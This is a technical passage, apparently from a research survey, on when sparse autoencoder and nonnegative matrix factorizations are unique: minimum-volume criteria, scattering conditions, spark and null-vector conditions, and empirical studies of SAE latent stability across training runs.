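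The sum constraint doesn't rule out any solutions, because it only fixes the scale of each latent. But the criterion doesn't work without it, because we could then make the volume as small as we like by shrinking the atoms and enlarging the codes.

### The shear and the volume

The upward shear, which adds εz₂ to z₁ and subtracts εd₁ from d₂, leaves the area of the parallelogram unchanged, but the new first latent has a total of 1 + ε. Rescaling that latent to a total of one multiplies d₁ by 1 + ε, so the area grows by a factor of 1 + ε and the determinant grows by a factor of (1 + ε)².

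In the first worked example, both latents have a total of 4. After rescaling, the atoms are (8, −4) and (−4, 8), and the determinant is 48² = 2,304. The shear with ε = 1 raises the first latent's total to 8. The rescaled atoms are then (16, −8) and (−12, 12), and the determinant is 96² = 9,216, four times as large.

The reverse shear, which replaces z₁ with z₁ − εz₂, would reduce the determinant by a factor of (1 − ε)². It is not allowed if latent 2 is ever active alone, because the new first latent would be negative on that input. Each latent in the worked example is active alone once, so the original factorization is the only one with the smallest volume.

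### Sufficiently scattered codes

With more than two latents, the codes don't have to include an input for each latent alone. Fu and colleagues require them to be sufficiently scattered, which is a condition on the cone of all their nonnegative combinations. This cone must contain the circular cone

C = {v : v₁ + … + v_m ≥ √(m − 1)·‖v‖}.

We have to scale each latent to a total of one before checking this, because rescaling a latent changes the cone of the codes but not C.

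With three latents, we can draw the condition in a triangle. Dividing each code by the sum of its entries turns it into a point whose coordinates are the three latents' shares of that sum. The corners of the triangle are codes with one active latent, and the sides are codes with at most two. The cone C becomes the circle inscribed in the triangle, which touches each side at its midpoint. The codes are sufficiently scattered if the smallest convex polygon around them contains this circle, and if the only lines that touch the circle and have all the codes on one side are the triangle's own sides. With two latents, C is the whole nonnegative quadrant, so each latent must be active alone on some input.

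The theorem states that if the true codes are sufficiently scattered, the minimum-volume criterion recovers D and Z up to order and scale. D only needs full column rank, so its entries can have either sign and its atoms can overlap.

The proof uses the fact that any competing factorization has codes QZ for some invertible Q. Its determinant is then det(DᵀD)/det(Q)². The rows of Q sum to one because each latent totals one in both factorizations. Each row q also has a nonnegative inner product with every code, and hence with every vector in C. A vector with this property is no longer than the sum of its entries, so ‖q‖ ≤ 1. By Hadamard's inequality, |det Q| is at most the product of the row lengths, which is at most one, so the competing volume can't be smaller than the original. Equal volumes require every row to have length one, and the condition on tangent lines then implies that Q is a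 permutation.

Three small datasets show how the result depends on the codes. Each consists of the six orderings of a single code.

| Codes | Does the polygon contain the circle? | Smallest-volume factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Orderings of (3, 1, 0) | Yes, with room at the corners | The original |
| Orderings of (2, 1, 0) | Yes, but its edges touch the circle | A tie between at least two |
| Orderings of (3, 2, 0) | No | A different factorization, with 41% of the original determinant |

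The largest share toward each corner is 2/3 on the circle, and 3/4, 2/3 and 3/5 in the first, second and third datasets. In the second dataset, replacing every coefficient z with 2 − z turns (2, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 2) and gives an equally good factorization.

The third case is more worrying than a tie because the solution is unique but wrong, and the error could not be detected from the fit. The criterion replaces (3, 2, 0) with (0, 1.25, 3.75), a multiple of (0, 1, 3). The solution is unique because these new codes are sufficiently scattered.

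An older version of the criterion requires the entries of each code to sum to one, so the data lie in a simplex with the atoms as corners, and minimizing the volume means finding the smallest such simplex. This version is easier to picture, but it restricts the data, and normalizing the data to meet the requirement works only when the dictionary is nonnegative. Fu and colleagues tested both versions in simulations with 35% of the code entries set to zero. With Gaussian dictionaries, the new criterion recovered the latents with a mean squared error below 10⁻¹⁶, while the older one had an error above 1, no better than unrelated latents would give.

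### Volume criteria without the sign constraint

*Polytopic Matrix Factorization* (2022) presents a related method that allows other kinds of codes. It requires each code to lie in a chosen polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, and maximizes det(ZZᵀ). This is equivalent to minimizing det(DᵀD), because a change of factorization that multiplies one determinant by some factor divides the other by the same factor.

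Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, drop the sign constraint. They minimize the volume of the dictionary while holding the L1 norm of each latent at one. For nonnegative codes the L1 norm is the sum, so this is the criterion of Fu and colleagues, except that candidate codes may have negative entries. The criterion identifies the factors if a set of vectors derived from the codes lies inside a hypercube and the set's convex hull contains the unit ball. *BLISS* (2026) uses this result to identify linear systems with sparse inputs.

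Dropping the nonnegativity constraint changes which factorization has minimum volume in the first worked example. With the standard basis vectors as atoms, the codes are the activations themselves, (2, −1), (−1, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and each latent has an L1 norm of 6. The determinant is 36² = 1,296, which is smaller than the original 2,304. The minimum-volume criterion therefore selects the original factorization only because nonnegativity excludes this one.

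### Checking whether codes are scattered

To show that codes are not sufficiently scattered, it is enough to find one vector x that satisfies

Zᵀx ≥ 0, x₁ + … + x_m = 1 and ‖x‖ > 1.

Such a vector defines a new latent that is nonnegative on all the data but violates the length bound in the proof. For the orderings of (3, 2, 0), one such vector is (−½, ¾, ¾), with length 1.17. Showing that no such vector exists requires maximizing ‖x‖ over a polytope. The maximum is at a corner, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with m. The problem is NP-hard in general.

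A necessary condition is that, for each latent, the cone of the codes contains the vector with a zero for that latent and ones for all the others. A linear program can easily check this. The condition implies that each latent is zero on at least m − 1 inputs. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) reports that when the zeros are placed at random, m − 1 zeros per latent are enough with very high probability.

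SAE latents have far more zeros than this, but the zeros may not be in the right places. If latent 2 is active only when latent 1 is, we can subtract a small multiple of latent 2 from latent 1 without making it negative. The codes then fail the condition however sparse they are.

Gillis and Luce (2024) provide the first exact test in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*. They use the commercial solver Gurobi, which repeatedly divides the search region into smaller boxes and discards those that cannot contain a violation. This requires a bounded region, and they prove that if a violation exists, one exists with every entry of x between −1 and 1. The solver can stop as soon as it finds a violation, so it quickly rejects codes that fail badly. It is slowest on codes that barely pass or barely fail.

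For up to ten latents, the average time was at most 1.1 seconds with five inputs per latent and 6.3 seconds with ten inputs per latent. The method can handle a few dozen latents and a few thousand inputs, which is enough for some of the smaller semi-NMF models but not for a typical SAE. If the solver runs out of time without finding a violation, the codes are likely to pass, but the timeout doesn't prove that they do.

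Even a proof that the fitted codes are scattered would show only that the fitted factorization is the unique one with the smallest volume. The wrong codes for the (3, 2, 0) dataset would pass this test. Concluding that a factorization is correct requires assuming that the true codes are scattered, and nobody knows the true codes for a language model.

### An autoencoder with energy and weight penalties

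The conditions so far are sufficient but not necessary, and none of the criteria is a typical training loss for a neural network. Dorrell and colleagues study an objective closer to one and find a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Their data again have the form x = Dz with independent atoms. An autoencoder computes a code y = Wx + c and reconstructs the input as x = Vy + b. Both biases are free, the reconstruction must be exact, and y must be nonnegative on all the data. Subject to these constraints, training minimizes

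average of ‖y‖² + λ(‖W‖² + ‖V‖²).

The first term is the energy of the code, and the others penalize large weights. The encoder has no ReLU, so it is linear apart from its bias. The autoencoder succeeds if each of its latents depends on at most one true latent and every true latent has at least one latent that represents it. Recovery is therefore up to a shift, and several latents may be copies of each other.

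This problem is not convex in the codes. For example, suppose two inputs have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the latents gives an equally good solution, but halfway between the two solutions both inputs have the code (½, ½), so the decoder reconstructs them identically. Dorrell and colleagues avoid this by optimizing the similarity matrix K = YᵀY, which contains the inner product of every pair of codes (the columns of Y). In the example, K is the identity matrix for both solutions, so the average of the two matrices is also the identity.

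Every part of the problem is convex in K:

- The energy is the trace of K divided by the number of inputs.
- The smallest possible encoder penalty is a linear function of K, and the smallest possible decoder penalty is a convex one.
- The matrices K that come from nonnegative codes form a convex set, because stacking two sets of codes, each scaled by 1/√2, gives a nonnegative code whose K is the average of the two.

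The stacking step needs additional latents, so the argument assumes at least as many latents as inputs. If the best solution uses fewer, it remains the best when the unused latents are removed. The convex form helps with proofs, since any local optimum in K is global. It does not give a practical algorithm, because testing whether a matrix K comes from nonnegative codes is NP-hard.

### Tight scattering

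The condition that decides whether this autoencoder recovers the true latents is called tight scattering. First subtract each latent's mean, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is at least as close to the mean as its maximum. Let σₖ² be the variance of latent k, μₖ the distance from its mean down to its minimum, and Σ the covariance matrix of the latents. Then define

F = λT(DᵀD)T − λ(DᵀD)⁻¹ − Σ,

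where T is diagonal and its entries satisfy

tₖ² = [σₖ² + μₖ² + λ((DᵀD)⁻¹)ₖₖ] / [λ(DᵀD)ₖₖ].

The codes are tightly scattered if their convex hull contains the ellipsoid xᵀF⁻¹x = 1 and, as with the circle, every plane that touches the ellipsoid and has all the codes on one side is perpendicular to one of the latents' axes. The diagonal entries of F are μₖ², so the ellipsoid extends exactly as far as each latent's minimum. Its tilt depends on the off-diagonal entries.

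If the atoms are orthogonal, those entries are −Σⱼₖ. For two latents, the ellipse then touches the line where latent 1 is at its minimum, and at the point of contact latent 2 is Σ₁₂/μ₁ above its mean. Positively correlated latents therefore need some inputs on which one is off and the other is well above average.

To prove the theorem, Dorrell and colleagues start from the best solution with one autoencoder latent for each true latent and check whether a small change can lower the loss. If the hull contains the ellipsoid, no small change can, and by convexity this local optimum is global. If part of the ellipsoid lies outside the hull, adding a weak latent that mixes several true ones lowers the loss. This takes only one spare latent, so containment is necessary whenever the autoencoder has more latents than D has atoms.

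The sufficiently scattered condition involves only the codes, but tight scattering also depends on the dictionary through DᵀD. In one simulation, the autoencoder recovered the latents when their atoms were orthogonal and mixed them when the atoms had a negative inner product. In another, it mixed the latents when their atoms were orthogonal but recovered them when the atoms had a suitable positive inner product.

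On–off latents show where this dependence comes from. Suppose two latents are each 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 otherwise, all four combinations occur, and r is the probability that one is active given that the other is. Their atoms have unit length and inner product g, and λ is small. Now add a third latent that responds weakly to the sum z₁ + z₂, with strength β. To leading order, the changes in the loss are:

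| Term | Change |
|---|---|
| Energy | +2β²p(1 + r) |
| Decoder weights | −2β²p(1 + g) |
| Total | 2β²p(r − g) |

The mixed latent lowers the loss whenever g is greater than r, because overlapping atoms share a direction that a shared latent can decode with less loss. For independent latents, r equals p, so mixing lowers the loss for latents active on 1% of inputs when their atoms have an inner product above 0.01. About 39% of pairs of random directions in 768 dimensions exceed this. But with g = 0.3, the best mixed solution has a loss only about 1% below that of the separate latents, so training might not find it.

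Minimizing volume would recover the same two latents for any g below 1, because each is sometimes active alone. With the same D and Z, one criterion recovers the true latents and another selects a mixture, so uniqueness depends on the criterion as well as on the data and codes.

Dorrell and colleagues also replace the exact fit with a squared-error term. A similar condition applies, with a matrix F that depends on the strength of the penalties and must be found by numerical search. In a simulation on one dataset, the autoencoder recovered the latents when regularization was weak and mixed them when it was strong.

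### When only permutations keep a code nonnegative

The convex form leads to a second result, which doesn't refer to a true dictionary. If an objective is strictly convex in K, all its best solutions have the same K, and any two with the same number of latents differ by a rotation. So if every rotation of the code makes some entry negative, except those that only reorder the latents, every best solution contains the same latents.

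Dorrell and colleagues prove that this happens when the convex hull of the codes contains an ellipsoid centered at the mean code and the same condition holds on where the two touch. Here F can be any positive definite matrix whose diagonal entries are the squared means of the latents. It is enough for the hull to contain one such ellipsoid that meets the touching condition, whereas tight scattering requires a specific ellipsoid.

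To see why, let o be a row of the rotation and z̄ the mean code. The new latent must be nonnegative on the whole ellipsoid, which requires (o·z̄)² ≥ oᵀFo. Summing over all rows gives ‖z̄‖² on the left, because rotations preserve length, and the trace of F on the right, which is also ‖z̄‖². Every inequality must therefore be an equality, and the touching condition then forces each row to be a coordinate vector. Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that the condition is also necessary.

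The result applies to grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. Two cells with different spacings satisfy the condition unless one cell's spatial frequency is close to a multiple of the other's. This matches the biological finding that grid cells form separate groups whose frequencies are not multiples of one another.

Sometimes only groups of latents are identifiable. If every combination of values from two groups occurs in the data, Dorrell and colleagues show that no optimal code mixes the groups, even if the latents within a group can still rotate among themselves. (They also use the convex form to study when a single variable gets two opposite latents.)

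### Exponential variables and a classifier

The results so far rely on the assumption that the activations are linear in the latents. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) starts instead with a network that has to undo a nonlinear transformation. Each input comes from one of several equally common classes and is an unknown invertible function of nonnegative hidden variables. Within a class, these variables are independent and exponentially distributed. Their means differ between classes, but the product of the means is the same for every class. The network learns to predict the class using a layer of ReLU units followed by a linear readout.

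Their theorem applies at exact capacity, where the layer has as many units as there are hidden variables, and the readout depends on all of them. At the optimum of the classification loss, the layer's activations are then As, where s is the vector of hidden variables and A is an invertible matrix. Because s can lie anywhere in the nonnegative orthant, including on its axes, the activations are nonnegative only if A has no negative entries. Semi-NMF has the same ambiguity, which includes every upward shear, when each latent is sometimes active alone.

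An energy penalty removes it. Suppose the total variance of the units within classes is fixed at C. For an exponential variable, the squared mean equals the variance, so the average squared activity of the layer is

2C + 2 Σⱼ Σ_{i<k} AⱼᵢAⱼₖ E[rᵢrₖ],

where rᵢ is the mean of variable i within a class and the expectation is over classes. No term in the sum is negative, so the energy is lowest when each unit responds to only one variable. A is then a permutation with positive scalings. Fixing the variance is necessary because the network could otherwise reduce the energy just by shrinking its activations and enlarging the readout.

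Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with five variables, 100 classes and ten random initializations. They measured success by the average correlation between each variable and its matched unit. Training used weight decay, which penalizes large weights, instead of the exact energy constraint. The results after one million updates are:

| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median final correlation | Median updates to reach 0.90, successful runs |
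|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

Without weight decay, a linear transformation of the units still recovered the variables almost perfectly, so most of the remaining error came from units mixing the variables. This supports the claim that nonnegativity must be combined with a penalty to separate the variables.

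The evidence that the units must be nonnegative is weaker. With weight decay of 0.03, units without a ReLU reached a correlation of 0.968, compared with 0.994 for ReLU units in the same tests. Whether the hidden variables were nonnegative mattered much more. When Zhou and Klindt flipped the sign of each variable with probability 0.1, the correlation dropped to 0.770, and with probability 0.5 it dropped to 0.049. Moderate dependence between the variables did little harm. Replacing the exponential distribution with a log-normal one of the same mean reduced the correlation to 0.668, but Gamma and Weibull distributions left it above 0.98.

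The theorem concerns a network's own neurons, and it assumes exact capacity, which rules out superposition. A second theorem by Zhou and Klindt covers sparse variables that outnumber the dimensions.

### Which premises SAEs violate

None of these theorems applies to a typical SAE:

| | Minimum volume | Affine autoencoder | Exponential variables | Typical SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | At most d, with independent atoms | At most d true latents, with independent atoms | As many units as variables | More than d |
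| Fit | Exact | Exact, or squared error in the extension | Optimal classification | Approximate |
| What fixes the scale | Total of each latent | Weight penalties | Variance within classes | Unit-length atoms |
| What is minimized | Volume of the atoms | Energy and squared weights | Energy | Error, with an L1 penalty or a limit on active latents |

The difference in penalties is the easiest to reconcile. If b is known, the fit is exact, the atoms are independent and each latent is sometimes active alone, an L1 penalty with unit-length atoms also makes the factorization unique. On an input where only latent k is active, any competing factorization must build dₖ from its own atoms with nonnegative coefficients. By the triangle inequality, these coefficients sum to at least one, and to exactly one only if a single atom is used. Each unit of an original coefficient therefore adds at least one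 to the L1 norm of the new code, and more if several atoms are combined. When no latent is ever active alone, the L1 penalty, like the volume, can favor the wrong factorization. With orthogonal atoms and the orderings of (3, 2, 0) as codes, the wrong factorization has an L1 norm of 4.36 per input, compared with 5 for the original.

The extension by Dorrell and colleagues to imperfect reconstruction suggests that the factorization can still be unique when the fit is approximate, but its penalties differ from those of a standard SAE. One of their convex problems is a one-layer ReLU autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, which they describe as a sparse autoencoder. This penalty sums each latent's coefficients over all inputs and then squares the total, so it differs from the usual L1 penalty. Convexity also requires at least as many latents as inputs, while SAEs have far fewer latents than training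 inputs. Tight scattering has not been extended to this case.

Dependent atoms are a more basic obstacle. When m is greater than d, the m-by-m matrix DᵀD has rank at most d, so its determinant is zero for every dictionary and minimizing volume can't single one out. The first step of the proof also fails, because two exact factorizations no longer have to be related by an invertible matrix Q. *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) therefore uses a different objective, which combines a weighted L1 penalty with the logarithm of the dictionary's volume. It also requires a stronger form of scattering.

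## Uniqueness with more latents than dimensions

When m is greater than d, the atoms are linearly dependent, and an activation can have many exact codes even if we know the dictionary. Only sparsity can then make the codes unique. If we also have to learn the dictionary, the data must contain enough different combinations of atoms to distinguish them.

### Codes for a known dictionary

A null vector of D is any v ≠ 0 with Dv = 0. Two distinct exact codes of the same activation differ by a null vector, so the null vectors determine whether codes are unique.

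If z and z′ are different signed k-sparse codes of the same activation, then v = z − z′ is a nonzero null vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Conversely, we can split any such null vector into two different k-sparse codes that give the same activation. Signed k-sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when every nonzero null vector has more than 2k nonzero entries, or equivalently when any 2k atoms are linearly independent. Hillar and Sommer (2011) call this the spark condition in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*

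If two different nonnegative k-sparse codes z and z′ decode to the same activation, their difference v = z − z′ is a nonzero null vector of the decoder. Because the codes are nonnegative, v can be positive only where z is positive and negative only where z′ is positive, so it has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. Conversely, if a nonzero null vector has at most k positive and at most k negative entries, its positive entries form one nonnegative k-sparse code, and its negative entries with their signs reversed form another code of the same activation. Nonnegative k-sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when no nonzero null vector has at most k positive and at most k negative entries.

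This condition is weaker than the spark condition. For example, a null vector with three positive entries and one negative entry makes signed 2-sparse codes ambiguous but leaves nonnegative 2-sparse codes unique. In each dictionary below, all null vectors are multiples of the one shown. The vectors e₁, …, e₅ are the standard basis vectors in five dimensions.

| Atoms | Null vector | k | Signed codes unique? | Nonnegative codes unique? |
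|---|---|---|---|---|
| d and −d | (1, 1) | 1 | no | yes |
| d and −d | (1, 1) | 2 | no | no |
| Three in the plane, 120 degrees apart | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | no | yes |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | no | no |
| e₁, …, e₅ and e₁ + e₃ + e₅ | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | no | yes |

With the atoms d and −d, the activation 3d has two signed 1-sparse codes, (3, 0) and (0, −3), but only (3, 0) is nonnegative. If two latents can be active (k = 2), we can raise both by the same amount, to (4, 1) or (5, 2), without changing the reconstruction. Choosing the sparsest nonnegative code still selects (3, 0), and so does an L1 penalty, because 3 is less than 4 + 1. A limit of two active latents doesn't, because (4, 1) and (5, 2) also satisfy it.

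Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) prove in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that the spark condition holds for almost every dictionary if d is at least 2k. Random atoms in 768 dimensions would therefore give unique codes at k = 64. But trained atoms are not random, and three atoms in one plane violate the condition for any k above 1. Checking the condition for a given dictionary is NP-hard.

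Nonnegativity can sometimes determine a code even when alternative codes may have any number of active latents. A nonnegative k-sparse code is the only nonnegative code of its activation if every nonzero null vector of the dictionary has more than k negative entries. *Non-negative Sparse Recovery at Minimal Sampling Rate* (2024) calls this the signed kernel condition. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that certain random matrices with an added row of ones satisfy it for k proportional to the number of atoms. The row of ones puts all the atoms strictly inside one half-space. The condition requires such a half-space, because otherwise some nonnegative combination of atoms equals zero, and its coefficients form a null vector with no negative entries. An SAE dictionary whose cone fills the whole space therefore needs sparsity to determine its codes.

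An L1 penalty can provide that sparsity. *Sparse Recovery of Positive Signals with Minimal Expansion* (2009) gives the matching condition that every nonzero null vector with at most k negative entries must have a positive sum. For d and −d, this holds at k = 1 but fails at k = 2, since minimizing the penalty never gives a code like (4, 1).

### Learning the dictionary as well

Now suppose we have only the activations. Hillar and Sommer ask when all exact factorizations of them with m atoms and k-sparse codes are the same, up to reordering the atoms and scaling them by nonzero factors.

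Suppose k = 1, no two atoms are parallel, and each atom occurs in at least one activation. A competing factorization must also represent each activation with a single atom, and one atom cannot represent two nonparallel activations. Its m atoms are therefore the original ones, rescaled. With nonnegative codes, the atoms only need to point in different directions, so even the pair d and −d can be recovered.

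For larger k, the proof first matches subspaces, then individual atoms. An activation's support is the set of latents active on it. Activations with the same support lie in the subspace spanned by the corresponding k atoms. If enough activations share a support, at least k of them must also share a support in the competing factorization, and the two supports then span the same subspace. Each atom is the direction shared by several of these subspaces. For instance, at k = 2, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 along atom 1.

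Hillar and Sommer require D to satisfy the spark condition, but they don't require this of the competing dictionary. In their version with random coefficients, k + 1 activations from every possible support are enough for uniqueness with probability one. An SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64 has more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible supports, so no real dataset could cover them all.

Garfinkle and Hillar require far fewer supports. Each atom must appear in the same number of supports and must be the only atom common to all the supports that contain it. With 64 atoms in an 8-by-8 grid and k = 8, the 8 rows and 8 columns are enough, out of 4.4 billion possible supports. But the proof still requires about 31 billion activations per support.

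The requirement about common atoms rules out the shear. It guarantees that latent 2 is sometimes active with k − 1 others that do not include latent 1. In those cases, adding a multiple of latent 2 to latent 1 produces k + 1 active latents.

Garfinkle and Hillar's result also covers noisy data, where the error in the recovered atoms is proportional to the noise. If the fitted dictionary has m̄ atoms instead of the true m, it still contains at least m − (r − 1)(m̄ − m) of the true atoms. In the grid example r is 2, so fitting 70 atoms instead of 64 still recovers at least 58 of the true ones.

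The last dictionary in the table can be recovered even though it doesn't satisfy the spark condition. Since e₁ + e₃ equals the sixth atom minus e₅, some signed 2-sparse codes are ambiguous. But if only neighbors in the cyclic order 1, …, 6 are active together, the data never contain these combinations, and the atoms are still unique.

All these theorems also apply to nonnegative codes, because a competing factorization with nonnegative codes is also a competing factorization with signed codes. Nonnegativity then makes the scaling positive. But the theorems don't use the weaker condition on null vectors, so they exclude any dictionary that contains both d and −d.

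*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses Hillar and Sommer's theorem to argue that TopK SAEs should learn consistent dictionaries. The argument requires zero reconstruction error and an encoder that recovers every k-sparse code from its reconstruction. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem on the amortization gap shows that a one-layer encoder can't do this for an overcomplete dictionary when two or more latents can be active together. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies to ideal sparse coding and doesn't establish that SAE training will be consistent.

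Song and colleagues tested the idea on 50,000 synthetic activations with 8 dimensions, 16 atoms and k = 3. There are 560 possible supports, so the random version of the theorem requires only 2,240 activations. After matching, the average absolute cosine similarity between true and learned atoms was 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. Two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would average roughly 0.6 on the same measure.

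Zhou and Klindt apply the spark condition to the activations of a classifier. The hidden variables s are k-sparse and may have either sign, and the labels depend on them only through a compressed measurement A*s, where any 2k columns of A* are linearly independent. If the layer has at least as many units as the labels have relevant dimensions, then at the optimum the part of its activation that affects the output equals As, where A has the same null vectors as A*. So s is the only k-sparse code of that part under A. Finding A from the activations still requires dictionary learning. If the layer has fewer units, its best activations are generally nonlinear in s, so there is no linear dictionary for sparse coding to recover.

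### Uniqueness with imperfect reconstruction

SAEs do not reconstruct exactly, so a nonzero Dv isn't enough to distinguish the codes z and z + v. If Dv is short, the two codes have nearly the same error.

The impossibility theorem by Nelson and colleagues shows that, for k ≥ 2, codes can be unstable even if the dictionary is stable. There is a dictionary of unit-length atoms for which every continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative with equally accurate reconstructions. The two encoders activate different latents on some inputs, provided the data use the ambiguous part of the dictionary. For example, when k = 2, the atoms can be (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. Both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.745, 0.745) are then codes for the activation (1, 1).

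The alternative codes in their proof can be negative. For example, the last two atoms produce (1, 0) only with coefficients 1.49 and −0.745. But a similar result holds for nonnegative codes if all the atoms lie in the cone generated by the first k atoms. Every reconstruction then has a nonnegative code that uses only those k atoms, and this code differs from the encoder's whenever the encoder uses any other atom.

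The construction places all the atoms in a k-dimensional subspace, so this dictionary could not reconstruct typical activations well. The theorem does not show that SAE training finds such dictionaries.

To exclude near-ties, Nelson and colleagues require

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for some δ < 1. The restricted isometry property, a standard condition in compressed sensing, demands this for every sufficiently sparse v. Their approximate version demands it only when the nonzero entries of v lie in the union of two supports that occur in the data. This makes it possible to estimate the condition on a trained SAE and to add a penalty for violating it. For two unit-length atoms, δ is the absolute value of their inner product. An exact antipodal pair therefore has δ = 1 and fails, even where nonnegative codes would be unique.

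Their near-identifiability theorem applies to two SAEs that both satisfy this condition. For each atom, there must be two observed supports that share only that atom. The codes on each support must also vary enough to fill a region of positive volume. If both SAEs then have a small enough error ε on every input, their dictionaries and codes agree up to a signed permutation, with differences proportional to ε. The proof follows the subspace argument above, with approximate matches in place of exact ones. For nonnegative codes, the sign flips matter little because two matched latents with opposite signs can satisfy the bound only if their coefficients are both small.

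The theorem requires a very small error. Even with δ = 0, ε can be at most ζ/(24√k), where ζ measures the diversity of codes that share a support and is at most 1 for activations of unit length. At k = 40, the squared error can therefore be at most about 0.00004. The lowest average that Nelson and colleagues report on a language model is 0.148, so the theorem doesn't apply to their trained SAEs.

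They later formalized the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original diversity assumption was too weak. That assumption guaranteed varied codes on each support of one SAE, but the proof needs varied codes that also share a support in the other SAE. The theorem described here uses the corrected assumption. Lean checks the matching argument and the error bounds, but not the step that derives the varied codes from the new assumption, which has a conventional written proof.

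### Retraining with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. The two training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in random initialization. They matched latents one to one between the SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by atoms. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

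Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Latents without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

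Song and colleagues report a more favorable result on the same model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens of residual-stream activations, and matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because pairs below 0.7 still contribute to an average. Song and colleagues also used smaller SAEs and chose the settings that gave the highest agreement across three runs. Agreement depended strongly on how often a latent was active, with an average similarity of 0.51 for latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million and 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

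The largest study is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents each, using the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if this happened in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it happened in at most 5%. They also compared types of SAE:

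| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Raising k made TopK SAEs less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. This fits the null-vector condition, which excludes more vectors as k grows and so becomes harder to satisfy. The L1 result also fits the theory, since an L1 penalty can favor one of two codes with the same number of active latents, while the TopK constraint does not distinguish between them. But the L1 SAE reconstructed its inputs less accurately.

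Paulo and Belrose agree that L1 training is more stable than TopK, and Chen and colleagues describe the methods the same way. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where their ReLU SAE had many rarely active latents that matched poorly. The ranking therefore seems to depend on training settings and on how a study counts rare latents.

Unstable latents contributed less to the reconstruction than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents activate less often, and removing the unstable latents still reduced the variance explained much less. The unstable latents more often responded to punctuation, capitalization or fragments of words.

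As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, while automatic interpretability scores could remain high. Stability therefore depends on structure that the network has learned, and a plausible explanation of a latent is not evidence that the latent would reappear in another training run.

### Stable atoms, unstable codes

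The studies above compare dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues also compared codes, in SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on 768-dimensional data. They tested four models, each of which adds one change to the one before:

- a standard TopK SAE
- AbsTopK, which allows negative codes
- AbsTopK with a penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition
- the penalized model with a five-step encoder in place of the one-layer encoder

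The synthetic activations were noiseless combinations of 4,096 true atoms, which were either independent random directions or draws from a mixture of clusters. The real activations came from Pythia-160M and DINOv2. In the table below, atom similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two runs. Code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The last column gives the code overlap when orthogonal matching pursuit, instead of the encoder, computes the codes from each learned dictionary.

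| Data | Model | Squared error | Atom similarity | Code overlap | Overlap with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent atoms | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| | + penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| | + five steps | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Clustered atoms | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
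| | + penalty | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| | + five steps | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| | + penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| | + five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
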